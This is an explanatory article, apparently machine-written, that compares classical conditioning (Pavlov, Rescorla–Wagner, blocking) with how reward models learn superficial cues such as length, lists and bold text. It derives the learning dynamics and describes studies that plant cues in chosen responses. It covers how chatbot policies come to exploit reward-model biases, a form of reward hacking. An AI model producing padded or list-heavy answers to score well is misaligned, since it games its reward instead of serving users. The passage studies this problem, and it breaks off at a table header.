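# Do reward models learn superficial cues as conditioned stimuli, and how can one tell?

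## What is a conditioned stimulus, and how is a reward model trained?

Chatbot developers train their systems partly on human judgments. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any answer with a single number, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Reward models often score an answer higher because it is long or formatted as a list, even when the content is no better. Classical conditioning, a well-tested theory that began with the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs, describes how an animal comes to respond to a signal that has no value in itself. It offers a possible explanation of how reward models come to favor length and lists.

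### Pavlov's procedure

Pavlov measured learning by counting drops of a dog's saliva. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a minor operation that moved the opening of the dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek, where an instrument could collect the saliva. The experimenter sat outside the dog's room because even a blink or a breath could disturb the result. Pavlov sounded a metronome and immediately gave the dog food, and he repeated this on several occasions. Afterwards, when the dog heard the metronome without getting food, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds and reached eleven drops within 45 seconds. The dog also turned to where its food usually came from and licked its lips.

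Food is the *unconditioned stimulus* in this arrangement because it produces a response without training. Food in the mouth starts salivation within one or two seconds. The metronome is at first a *neutral stimulus*, since its sound has no connection with eating. It becomes a *conditioned stimulus* once it has come to predict food and therefore produces salivation. Salivation at the sound is the *conditioned response*. Psychologists call the period in which this response builds up *acquisition*. *Classical Conditioning*, a section of OpenStax's psychology textbook, pairs acquisition with its opposite, *extinction*, which is the decline of a learned response when the signal comes without the outcome.

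Pavlov demonstrated extinction on the same dog. He sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at two-minute intervals without giving food, and the dog's salivation fell to 3 drops. Twenty-three minutes later, the same sound produced 6 drops. Pavlov concluded that extinction inhibits the learned connection rather than destroying it.

Almost anything an animal can perceive can serve as a signal. Pavlov's examples include a barely noticeable change in the loudness of a tone and the sudden end of a sound. The sight of meat is also a learned signal. Pavlov's colleague Dr Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone and found that they did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten these foods several times.

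Classical conditioning differs from *instrumental conditioning*, in which the result of an action makes that action more or less frequent. A rat that gets a food pellet only when it presses a lever learns that pressing brings food, and it presses more often. Pavlov's dog learned that a sound predicted food, which it got whether or not it salivated.

### Why pairing is not enough

The American psychologist Robert Rescorla spent much of his career correcting the popular account of Pavlov's result, which is that the dog linked sound and food because they came together often enough. In *Pavlovian Conditioning*, Rescorla (1988) quoted several textbook definitions based on repeated pairing and judged almost everything in them to be wrong.

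In Pavlov's laboratory, his colleague Dr Krestovnikov put acid into a dog's mouth and released the smell of vanilla 5 to 10 seconds later. After 427 repetitions, the smell still did not produce salivation. When he released another smell before the acid instead, 20 combinations were enough for that smell to produce salivation.

Order is only part of the trouble, because the word "pairing" covers two different things. *Contiguity* means that two events occur together, whatever happens when one of them is absent. *Contingency* is the difference a signal makes to the probability of the outcome:

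$$\text{contingency} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{signal}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no signal})$$

Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, drew this distinction and argued that conditioning depends on contingency. He left open exactly how the two probabilities combine; subtraction is the simplest choice. If a shock occurs in 40% of the periods with a tone and in 40% of equally long periods without one, an animal experiences many pairings of tone and shock, but the tone does not help it predict the shock.

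A year later Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, reported the test ("CS" stands for conditioned stimulus). He first taught 24 hungry rats to press a lever for food, so that he could detect fear by a drop in pressing. He then closed off the levers and, in five daily two-hour sessions, played each rat twelve two-minute tones per session. Eight rats received twelve half-second shocks per session at random times, regardless of the tone. Another eight had the same random schedule, but Rescorla cancelled every shock outside the tones, so both groups received the same number of shocks during tones, on average. The remaining eight also received shocks at random times, but only 2.4 per session, to match the total for the rats shocked only during tones.

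Rescorla then gave the levers back, played the tone without any shock, and compared the rate of pressing during the tone with the rate just before it. The rats whose shocks had come only with the tone pressed far less while it sounded. Both groups that had received random shocks kept pressing at about the same rate. Neither the number of pairings nor the number of shocks alone, then, determined how much the rats learned.

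His second experiment used 80 rats in ten groups and varied both probabilities. The table shows four of the groups to illustrate the point. Its third column gives the expected number of pairings, calculated from the 60 tones each rat heard over the five sessions.

| Chance of shock per two minutes with the tone | Chance of shock per two minutes without the tone | Expected shocks during tones | Fear of the tone |
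|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 24 | little or none |
| 0.4 | 0 | 24 | strongest of all groups with a 0.4 chance during the tone |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | little or none |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 | considerably stronger than with 0.4 and 0.4 |

Six pairings of tone and shock produced more fear of the tone when the tone predicted the shock than 24 pairings did when it didn't. Across the ten groups, a higher chance of shock during the tone increased this fear, and a higher chance of shock without the tone reduced it.

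The contingency can also be negative. If shocks come only while the tone is off, the tone comes to signal safety. Rescorla therefore objected to a common control group in which the experimenter never presents the signal and shock close together, because those animals can learn that the signal means no shock. He proposed a "truly random" control, which schedules the two events independently, so that some pairings occur by chance and the signal carries no information about the shock. The rats with random shocks in the 1968 experiment were such a control.

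Contingency describes when learning happens, but it doesn't show that a rat calculates probabilities, and theorists still disagree about the mechanism. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, a translation of a 1980 review, quotes Rescorla himself as uncomfortable with the idea that animals tally events over long periods to arrive at estimates. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, objected that nobody can say how many "trials" a long tone contains, so a probability per trial has no clear meaning. They instead measured the factor by which the start or end of a tone raises the rate of reward above the session average, and in their rats the logarithm of that factor predicted how strongly behaviour changed. Like Rescorla's measure, theirs compares what happens with the signal to what happens without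 it. That comparison is the part of the theory that matters most for reward models, but the theory also includes blocking, in which an animal that already has one reliable signal learns little about a second, and overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a weak signal when a strong one accompanies it.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Researchers call the language model in this last step the *policy*.

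The data consist of *preference pairs*, each containing a prompt $x$, a response $y^c$ that the annotator chose, and a response $y^r$ that they rejected. In its basic form, the label records which response the annotator preferred but not why. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

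Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and changing its output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public collection of human preferences, started with Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and added a layer that converts the model's internal representation of the end of the response into a single score, $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. This score combines everything the model has registered about the response, from its accuracy to its bullet points.

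No annotator ever supplies a correct score. The link between scores and labels comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical rule from 1952, which *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) sets out in its standard form. The probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

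The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Training looks for weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^c) - r_\theta(x,y^r)\big)\big]$$

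If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss. If it scores two points lower, the pair adds 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the recorded order. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes it.

Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a small teaching program, notes that adding the same constant to every response's score changes no preference probability, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Suppose that a list adds a fixed amount to a response's score. If both responses in a pair contain lists, that amount cancels, and the pair gives no information about whether lists deserve a bonus. Here too, the number of pairings alone does not determine what the model learns. A feature could appear in nine out of ten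 chosen responses and still provide no information about whether to reward it, if the rejected response in each of those pairs had it too.

A reward model is trained to predict recorded choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the model approximates human preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes. Any property of the text that helps predict the preference label can therefore lower the loss. A *cue* is a surface feature of a response, such as its length, a list, bold text or a hedging phrase. A *spurious cue* predicts the preference label in training but does not itself make a response better. The loss has no term that distinguishes spurious cues from features that do make a response better.

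### From the score to the chatbot

Once the reward model is ready, developers usually freeze it and train the policy against it. The policy $\pi$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

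where the KL term measures how far the policy's output has drifted from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It optimises the policy directly from preference pairs (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026). For the best policy under the objective above, the difference between two responses' scores can be written in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them, so DPO can use those probabilities instead of the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss.

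### A provisional mapping

In reward model training, the cue is the candidate signal, corresponding to Pavlov's metronome. The "chosen" label is the candidate outcome, corresponding to food, and the score is the candidate response, corresponding to saliva. This mapping is provisional, partly because a label is a record in a file and a reward model has no innate response to it. But in both cases the outcome does not depend on the response. The label is in the dataset before training starts and stays the same whatever score the network produces, just as Pavlov's dog got food whether or not it salivated.

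Contingency also has a measurable counterpart in preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted surface features in 2,500 preference pairs from Skywork, a training dataset for several widely used reward models. Where only one response had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time and the unstructured response 34.5% of the time, a difference of 31 percentage points. Where only one response had technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a difference of about 9 points.

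In Rescorla's terms, real training data contains a positive contingency, and for lists it is not small. A reward model could learn this contingency, but its presence in the data doesn't show that the model has learned it. It also doesn't show that lists are a spurious cue, because annotators may have found lists easier to read, or the structured responses may have been more complete.

The mapping applies to the reward model, and the policy needs separate treatment. Lambert compares the reward model's role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since it supplies the signal from which the policy learns. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the score changes how likely such responses are in future. This resembles the rat at its lever much more than the dog and the metronome. A chatbot that answers everything in bullet points may do so because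 its reward model overvalues them, but it may also have picked up the habit from the example answers in an earlier stage of training. Its style alone is not enough to tell which. Tests of whether a cue works as a conditioned stimulus should therefore start with the reward model, by looking at how its scores change during training and which features affect them afterwards.

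## Does a reward model's training update follow the rule of conditioning?

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for how much an animal learns from a single trial. A reward model also learns in small steps, each from one preference pair or a batch of them, and calculus gives a formula for the size of each step. The two formulas are nearly the same because both multiply the presence of a cue by an error that all the cues share. Their differences determine whether a cue's weight ever stops growing and how long an established cue can slow learning about a new one.

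### The two rules side by side

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives every signal an *associative strength* $V$, which measures how strongly the signal predicts the outcome. After a trial, the strength of a signal $x$ that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_x = \alpha_x\,\eta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_{i\ \text{present}} V_i\Big)$$

The constant $\alpha_x$ is the signal's *salience*, or how noticeable it is, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The target $\lambda$ is the most strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials without the outcome. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the outcome and the summed prediction from all the signals present. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for theories of conditioning, identifies this sum as the rule's innovation. Earlier equations compared the outcome with the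 prediction from one signal alone.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and salience times learning rate is 0.2. A tone that always comes with food gains 0.2 in strength on the first trial, 0.16 on the second and 0.128 on the third, because the error shrinks as the prediction improves. If a light that already has a strength of 1 accompanies the tone from the start, the error is zero and the tone gains no strength.

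The simplest reward model is linear. It describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as accuracy, length and the presence of a list, and it computes the score as a weighted sum, $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Let $\Delta\phi$ stand for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi)$, and a gradient step with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

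$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

The model assigns probability $\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi)$ to the recorded choice, so the bracket is the probability it assigns to the opposite choice. This error is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 0.88 when it trails by two. Every weight moves by the same error times its own feature difference. If the feature is whether a response contains a list, the difference is 1 when only the chosen response has one, −1 when only the rejected response does, and 0 otherwise.

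| Part of the rule | Rescorla–Wagner | Linear reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | associative strength of a signal | weight of a feature |
| Presence of the cue | 1 or 0 | chosen minus rejected: 1, 0 or −1 |
| Target | $\lambda$, or 0 without the outcome | a probability of 1 for the recorded choice |
| Shared prediction | sum of the strengths present | $\sigma$ of the weighted sum of differences |

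The square of a feature's difference also corresponds to salience, $\alpha_x$. If the difference is 2 instead of 1, the feature's weight changes twice as much at a given error, and its contribution to the score, which is weight times difference, changes four times as much.

The two updates resemble each other because both are close to the *delta rule*, an algorithm that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960. The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to its input times the difference between the target and the output. Sutton and Barto observed in 1981 that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is nearly identical to it, and they repeated the point in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987). The reward-model step is a delta rule in which the logistic function converts the output into a probability before the comparison with the target.

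Sutton and Barto also pointed out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, so it can't predict how the interval between signal and outcome affects conditioning, although that effect is strong in animals. This weakness matters much less for reward models, because a preference pair has no such interval. Still, a similar formula doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Dawson (2008) showed that two formally equivalent accounts of learning can predict different results for a number of conditioning experiments, and attributed this to differences between their algorithms.

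Real reward models are deep networks, and their features are not a fixed list. The gradient step for any such network is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(r_\theta(x,y^c) - r_\theta(x,y^r))\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^r)\big)$$

The update has the same shared error as before and differs only in the last factor, which is now each internal weight's effect on the score difference instead of a cue's presence. This factor changes during training because the network's internal representation changes along with its scores.

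Some psychologists would also object to a fixed salience because they think the attention an animal pays to a signal depends on experience. Fixman and colleagues implement two rival theories of this kind. In Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, animals attend most to the best available predictors, whereas in John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's, they attend most to signals with uncertain consequences. Experiments support each theory. A deep reward model is closer to Mackintosh's theory in this respect, since training strengthens the internal features that help to predict the label.

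### How the rules measure contingency

Rescorla's rats feared a tone only when it changed the probability of shock. The Rescorla–Wagner rule reproduces this result without any calculation of probabilities, provided that the experimental chamber itself counts as a signal. The chamber is always present. In periods without the tone, its strength moves toward the probability of shock in those periods. In periods with the tone, the combined strength of chamber and tone moves toward the probability of shock during the tone. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the learning rate is the same with and without shock, the tone's own strength settles on average at

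$$V_{\text{tone}} = P(\text{shock} \mid \text{tone}) - P(\text{shock} \mid \text{no tone})$$

which is the contingency. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, the chamber ends with a strength of 0.4 and the tone with none. With 0.4 and 0, the tone ends with 0.4.

A reward model doesn't need a background cue like the chamber, because each training pair already contains a comparison. A cue that both responses share cancels out of the update, as it does out of the loss.

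The pairs in which the cue differs determine where its weight settles. Suppose that exactly one response in each pair has a list, that the responses are otherwise equally good, and that the one with the list wins 65% of the time. This is roughly the rate at which list-like responses won in the Skywork data, although nobody had equalised the quality of those pairs. When the list wins, its weight $w$ rises by $\eta(1-\sigma(w))$. When it loses, the weight falls by $\eta\,\sigma(w)$. The average change is

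$$0.65\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big) - 0.35\,\sigma(w) = 0.65 - \sigma(w)$$

in units of the step size. It vanishes when $\sigma(w) = 0.65$, so the weight settles at $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. A response with a list then scores 0.62 points more than an equally good one without.

The final weight doesn't depend on the number of informative pairs. If only one pair in ten has a list on exactly one side, the weight still approaches 0.62, but takes about ten times as long. If training lasts long enough, a rare cue that wins 65% of its comparisons ends up with more weight than a common one that wins 55%. This is similar to Rescorla's finding that six shocks during the tone could produce more fear than 24.

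### Weights that keep growing

If the list wins every time, no weight satisfies the condition. The error $1-\sigma(w)$ shrinks as $w$ grows but never reaches zero, so each new pair adds a little more weight. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, by contrast, the strength of a perfectly reliable signal approaches a limit of $\lambda$.

The weight grows slowly. If the steps are very small, the update approximates the differential equation $dw/dt = 1/(1+e^{w})$, where one unit of time is, for example, 100 pairs at a step size of 0.01. Starting from zero, the weight satisfies $w + e^{w} = t + 1$. It reaches 2.18 after 10 units, 4.57 after 100 and 6.90 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 points. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) derives similar logarithmic growth for a network with one hidden layer, under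 strong assumptions about its starting weights and its data. The paper compares the usual logistic loss with the hinge loss, under which learning stops once the output passes a fixed threshold. The unlimited growth therefore comes from the choice of loss, and a loss like the hinge would give the reward model a ceiling something like an animal's.

Disagreement between annotators usually limits the weight a cue gets, as it did for the list, which lost 35% of its comparisons. Developers can also limit the weight by stopping training early or penalising large weights. But if responses with a cue never lose in the training data, the data don't limit the cue's weight, which then depends on how long training lasts.

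### Blocking and overshadowing

The psychologist Leon Kamin ran the best-known test of the shared error in the late 1960s. An animal first learns that one signal, such as a light, predicts an outcome. The experimenter then presents the light together with a second signal, such as a tone, and the same outcome follows. When the experimenter later presents the tone alone, the animal responds weakly or not at all, even though the outcome followed the tone every time in training. This effect is called *blocking*. In the Rescorla–Wagner account, the light already predicts the outcome, so no error remains to strengthen the tone's association with it.

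*Overshadowing* needs no earlier training. When two new signals appear together from the beginning, each ends up weaker than it would have been alone, because the same error updates both. The more salient signal gains more strength.

Blocking is a well-known effect, but laboratories do not always reproduce it. Maes and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had failed to produce it in all fifteen of their experiments. Soto replied in 2018 that the kind of stimuli they used could explain the failures. This dispute is about animal behavior and does not affect the consequences of the reward-model update, which follow from the mathematics.

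Take a quality cue, for instance a feature that detects correct answers, and a new cue such as bold text. Both always appear on the chosen side only. Each weight then grows at the rate $1/(1+e^{s})$, where $s$ is the sum of the two weights. Integrating gives

$$s + e^{s} = 2t + s_0 + e^{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the sum at the start. If the quality cue starts at 3 and the new cue at 0, the right-hand side after 10 time units is $20 + 3 + 20.09 = 43.09$, which gives $s \approx 3.67$. The two weights have grown by equal amounts, so the new cue has reached about 0.34. If both start at 0, the right-hand side is 21, $s$ is about 2.90, and each cue has reached 1.45.

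| Training of the new cue | Weight after 10 time units | Weight after 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| alone, starting at 0 | 2.18 | 6.90 |
| with a second cue that also starts at 0 | 1.45 | 3.80 |
| with a quality cue that starts at 3 | 0.34 | 2.30 |

The middle row shows overshadowing and the bottom row shows blocking. After 10 units, the blocked cue has less than a quarter of the weight it would have had if its companion had also started at zero. After 1,000 units, it has three fifths. So with noiseless labels, an established cue slows the learning of a new one and keeps its weight permanently lower, but does not prevent it from being learned.

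Noisy labels make blocking complete. Suppose the two cues still always appear together, but annotators choose the response with both cues only 95.3% of the time. A quality cue with a weight of 3 already predicts that rate, since $\sigma(3) \approx 0.953$. The average error is therefore zero, and the new cue gains no weight however long training continues. If both cues had started at zero, each would have ended at 1.5.

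All of this depends on the cues always appearing together. If some pairs contain bold text without the better answer, or the better answer without bold text, and the labels are noisy, the linear model's loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start if it runs long enough. The order of training then matters only if training stops early. Developers also normally shuffle their preference pairs, so a reward model rarely goes through anything like Kamin's two stages. Overshadowing is the more likely effect in ordinary training, and it raises the question of which cue is more salient.

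### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues found the same competition in image classifiers and, in 2018, named it *gradient starvation*. They considered one feature that occurs in every example of a class and a second that occurs in only some of them. Neither occurs in the other class, so either feature alone is enough to identify the class. Once the network classifies examples correctly from the common feature, their error is small, so further training teaches it little about the rarer feature. If the rarer feature occurs in a tenth of the examples, then when the network is 99.99% confident about the common one, it can be at most 72% confident about an image with the rarer feature alone.

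They tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs by making every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker. A standard deep network trained on these pictures classified all the altered test pictures correctly, but its accuracy on the unaltered test pictures was 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. The ears, whiskers and body shapes were still there in the training pictures, but the network could tell cats from dogs by brightness alone.

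*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined this formally. One feature starves another if the trained network responds less to the second as the first becomes stronger in the data. The paper proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength when a very wide network that behaves almost linearly is trained with a cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. Cross-entropy for two classes has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score difference in place of the classifier's output. The result should therefore apply to reward models that meet the same conditions, though the paper's experiments used classifiers.

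The penalty would make blocking, the effect Kamin found, fade over time. When two cues always occur together at equal strength, the larger weight shrinks faster, so the cue trained earlier gradually loses its advantage and both weights end at the same value. Overshadowing would remain, because the penalty does not remove the advantage of a stronger feature.

A cue's strength also depends on how easily a network can extract it from the input. A linear model can imitate this through the size of the feature. Suppose the established cue has no head start, but differs by 2 between the chosen and rejected responses, while the new cue differs by 1. After 10 time units the new cue has a weight of 0.77, compared with 1.45 when both cues are the same size, and the stronger cue supplies four fifths of the score difference. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger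 and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of earlier studies, continuing to 2024, in which gradient descent fits the easier features first. Length and bullet points are presumably easy for a reward model to extract, and factual accuracy is presumably hard. If so, competition for the shared error would usually favour the superficial cues, which would overshadow quality.

### Where the weights end up

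Starvation concerns what happens during training. Moya and colleagues asked whether a spurious cue would still have weight at the end of training if the preference pairs were unlimited. They analysed DPO with a linear score and divided the features into *causal* ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones. Ordinary reward-model training is the special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and all the reference weights are zero.

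The logistic function makes the exact answer hard to write down, so they replaced it with a straight line. For a small score difference $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$; the approximation is off by less than 0.02 when $z$ lies between −1 and 1. For a reward model, the average update then becomes proportional to $\tfrac12\mu - \tfrac14\Sigma\theta$, where $\theta$ contains the learned weights, $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$, and $\Sigma$ holds the averages of the products of its entries. Setting the update to zero, with $\beta$ back in place, gives

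$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

For the list that wins 65% of its comparisons, $\mu$ is $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$ and $\Sigma$ is 1, so the formula gives a weight of 0.60. The exact value was 0.62.

With one quality feature $c$ and one cue $s$, the weight of the cue is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \dfrac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{ss} - \dfrac{\Sigma_{cs}^2}{\Sigma_{cc}}}$$

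The numerator contains both mechanisms that Moya and colleagues identify. *Mean spurious bias* is a non-zero $\mu_s$, meaning chosen responses have more of the cue on average. *Correlation leakage* comes from a non-zero $\Sigma_{cs}$, the average product of the quality difference and the cue difference. The table sets $\beta$, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ to 1, $\Sigma_{cs}$ to 0.4, and the average quality advantage of the chosen response to 0.5.

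| Average cue advantage of the chosen response | Weight of the cue | Weight of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.48 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

Better responses tend to have more of the cue in these data, so a quality advantage of 0.5 predicts a cue advantage of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. If the chosen responses have exactly this advantage, quality accounts for all of it and the cue gets no weight. The cue gets a bonus if their advantage is larger and a penalty if it is smaller, much as a tone that accompanies fewer shocks than usual comes to signal safety. Because the cue and quality are positively related, the leakage term lowers the cue's weight, although the name "leakage" can suggest that the cue receives some of the reward for quality.

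### What "generically" leaves out

According to the main theorem in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, the cue's weight is "generically" nonzero if either mechanism is present. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were drawn at random from a continuous range, the exact cancellation in the middle row would have zero probability.

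Preference data do not arise from such a draw, because the annotators' choices determine $\mu$. Suppose that the labels depend only on quality, that the model observes quality fully, and that the logistic model is correct. Then some vector of weights $\theta^\dagger$, with a zero in the place of the cue, gives the true choice probabilities. Take two responses A and B with a feature difference $d$, and let $p = \sigma(\theta^\dagger\cdot d)$ be the probability that annotators choose A. At the weights $\theta^\dagger$ the update is proportional to $(1-p)\,d$ when they choose A and to $-p\,d$ when they choose B. Its average is

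$$p\,(1-p)\,d - (1-p)\,p\,d = 0$$

This holds for every pair, without a linear approximation. If no feature duplicates another, the loss has a single minimum, so $\theta^\dagger$ is the optimum and the cue's weight is zero, even if the cue is far more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

The middle row of the table shows this case. If the true weights are 1 for quality and 0 for the cue, and score differences are small, then $\mu$ equals $\tfrac12\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, or 0.5 for quality and 0.2 for the cue. Unbiased, well-measured choices therefore produce the relation that looked like a coincidence. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. That assumption, together with logistic choices and fully observed quality, puts the data in the exceptional set. They anticipate part of this objection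 by noting that their theorem does not require logistic choices and depends only on the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The theorem is correct for arbitrary averages, but it doesn't show that labels based on quality alone would teach a reward model to value a correlated cue.

One of their simulations covers the exception. In it, annotators judged only the causal features, which were correlated with the spurious ones, and the model trained on 10,000 pairs. The spurious weights rose past the predicted values, then drifted downward but ended above them. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score differences too large for the straight-line approximation. One would also expect a rise followed by a decline if the optimum were close to zero and the run ended before reaching it.

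The cue's weight can rise even if the labels are unbiased. At the first step all scores are equal, so each weight moves in proportion to its feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and the cue gains weight because it is more common in chosen responses. In the example from the middle row, the approximate update takes the cue's weight from 0 to a peak of 0.15 after about 4 time units, when the weight on quality has reached 0.62. As the prediction comes to depend more on quality, the cue's weight falls to 0.10 after 10 units and 0.02 after 20. If training stops at the peak, the reward model favours a cue that it would have learned to ignore had training on the same data continued to the end.

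### What gives a cue lasting weight

Each of the proof's several premises can fail. For example, annotators may like the cue itself. If they pick the response with a list in 65% of equally accurate pairs because lists are quicker to read, the optimal reward model gives lists an extra 0.62 points, which correctly predicts their choices. Moya and colleagues say spurious features can arise when annotators prefer longer answers of the same content quality, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that such features don't affect preferences. When they simulated annotators who responded to both kinds of feature, the spurious weights stayed well away from zero.

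A cue can also gain weight without any such taste if the model measures quality poorly. In the middle row, labels follow quality alone. If the model's only measure of quality is a feature with as much noise as signal, the cue advantage is still 0.2 and the link with quality still 0.4, but $\Sigma_{cc}$ doubles to 2. The cue's weight rises from 0 to 0.22, and the quality feature's weight drops from 1.00 to 0.46, because the cue carries information about quality that the noisy feature misses. The premise that the model measures quality accurately is probably the most fragile in practice, since a network can count a response's words much more reliably than it can check its facts.

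Two further experiments by Moya and colleagues fit this explanation. In the first, a small neural network learned preferences that depended on a hidden quality variable. The causal features measured quality with a noise scale of 1.0 and a shortcut feature with only 0.15, so the shortcut was the more accurate measure. When the spurious features pointed the wrong way, the network chose correctly in only about a quarter of pairs. The second experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 comparisons of invented hotels. The better hotel, judged by price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities, always won. Lobby size, building age and number of employees had no effect on the label but correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's overall value. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time in similar test pairs, 74% when these details no longer correlated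 with value, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. To judge the hotels properly, the model had to weigh several facts against the guest's needs, whereas almost any of the irrelevant details gave the answer directly. The labels also contained no noise, and the model saw the data only once, so unfinished training may have contributed.

A model of the wrong form can have the same effect. Suppose annotators care whether an answer is complete, but the reward model can only add up correct points. If complete answers usually end with a summary, a bonus for summaries partly makes up for the model's inability to represent a threshold for completeness. A deep network can represent such thresholds, so this problem should be less serious than for a linear model, but the network may not learn them.

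The cue may also never appear apart from quality. In a small reward-model simulation by Moya and colleagues, the spurious feature differed in only one of three kinds of comparison, and there a particular causal feature differed by the same amount. Their effects cannot be separated with any amount of such data, and the theorem does not apply because it requires an invertible $\Sigma$. Gradient descent from zero would split the causal feature's true weight of 0.1 equally, giving each feature 0.05. The trained model did give the spurious feature weight, and more pairs of the same kind did not remove it.

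More data of the same kind does not help in any of these four cases, because it only makes the estimate of the same optimum more precise. Moya and colleagues therefore propose adding pairs of equally good responses with random labels. Longer training helps only where the weight is left over from the early steps.

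## If a cue is deliberately paired with chosen responses, does the reward model come to favour it?

The update rule predicts that a cue gains weight if it occurs only in chosen responses, even if it occurs in very few of them. Researchers can test this by adding a cue to chosen responses in the training data, training a reward model, and checking whether the model gives higher scores to responses with the cue. These experiments come closest to Pavlov's procedure because the experimenter controls the pairing.

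### Bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately paired bold text and lists with chosen responses. From UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt, they took 71,600 pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point. For their baseline, they deleted every sample that contained the cue being tested.

To make the planted pairs, they collected responses containing the cue from seven open language models and removed the cue from a copy of each. They labelled the original as chosen and the copy as rejected. Both had the same content, so quality could not explain the label. They then mixed different amounts of these pairs into the baseline data and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each mixture for one pass over the data.

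The test used 200 pairs per cue, built the same way. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the cue scores higher, so a model that ignores the cue should get about 50%. The second column of the table assumes the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs.

| Planted pairs added | Approximate number | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
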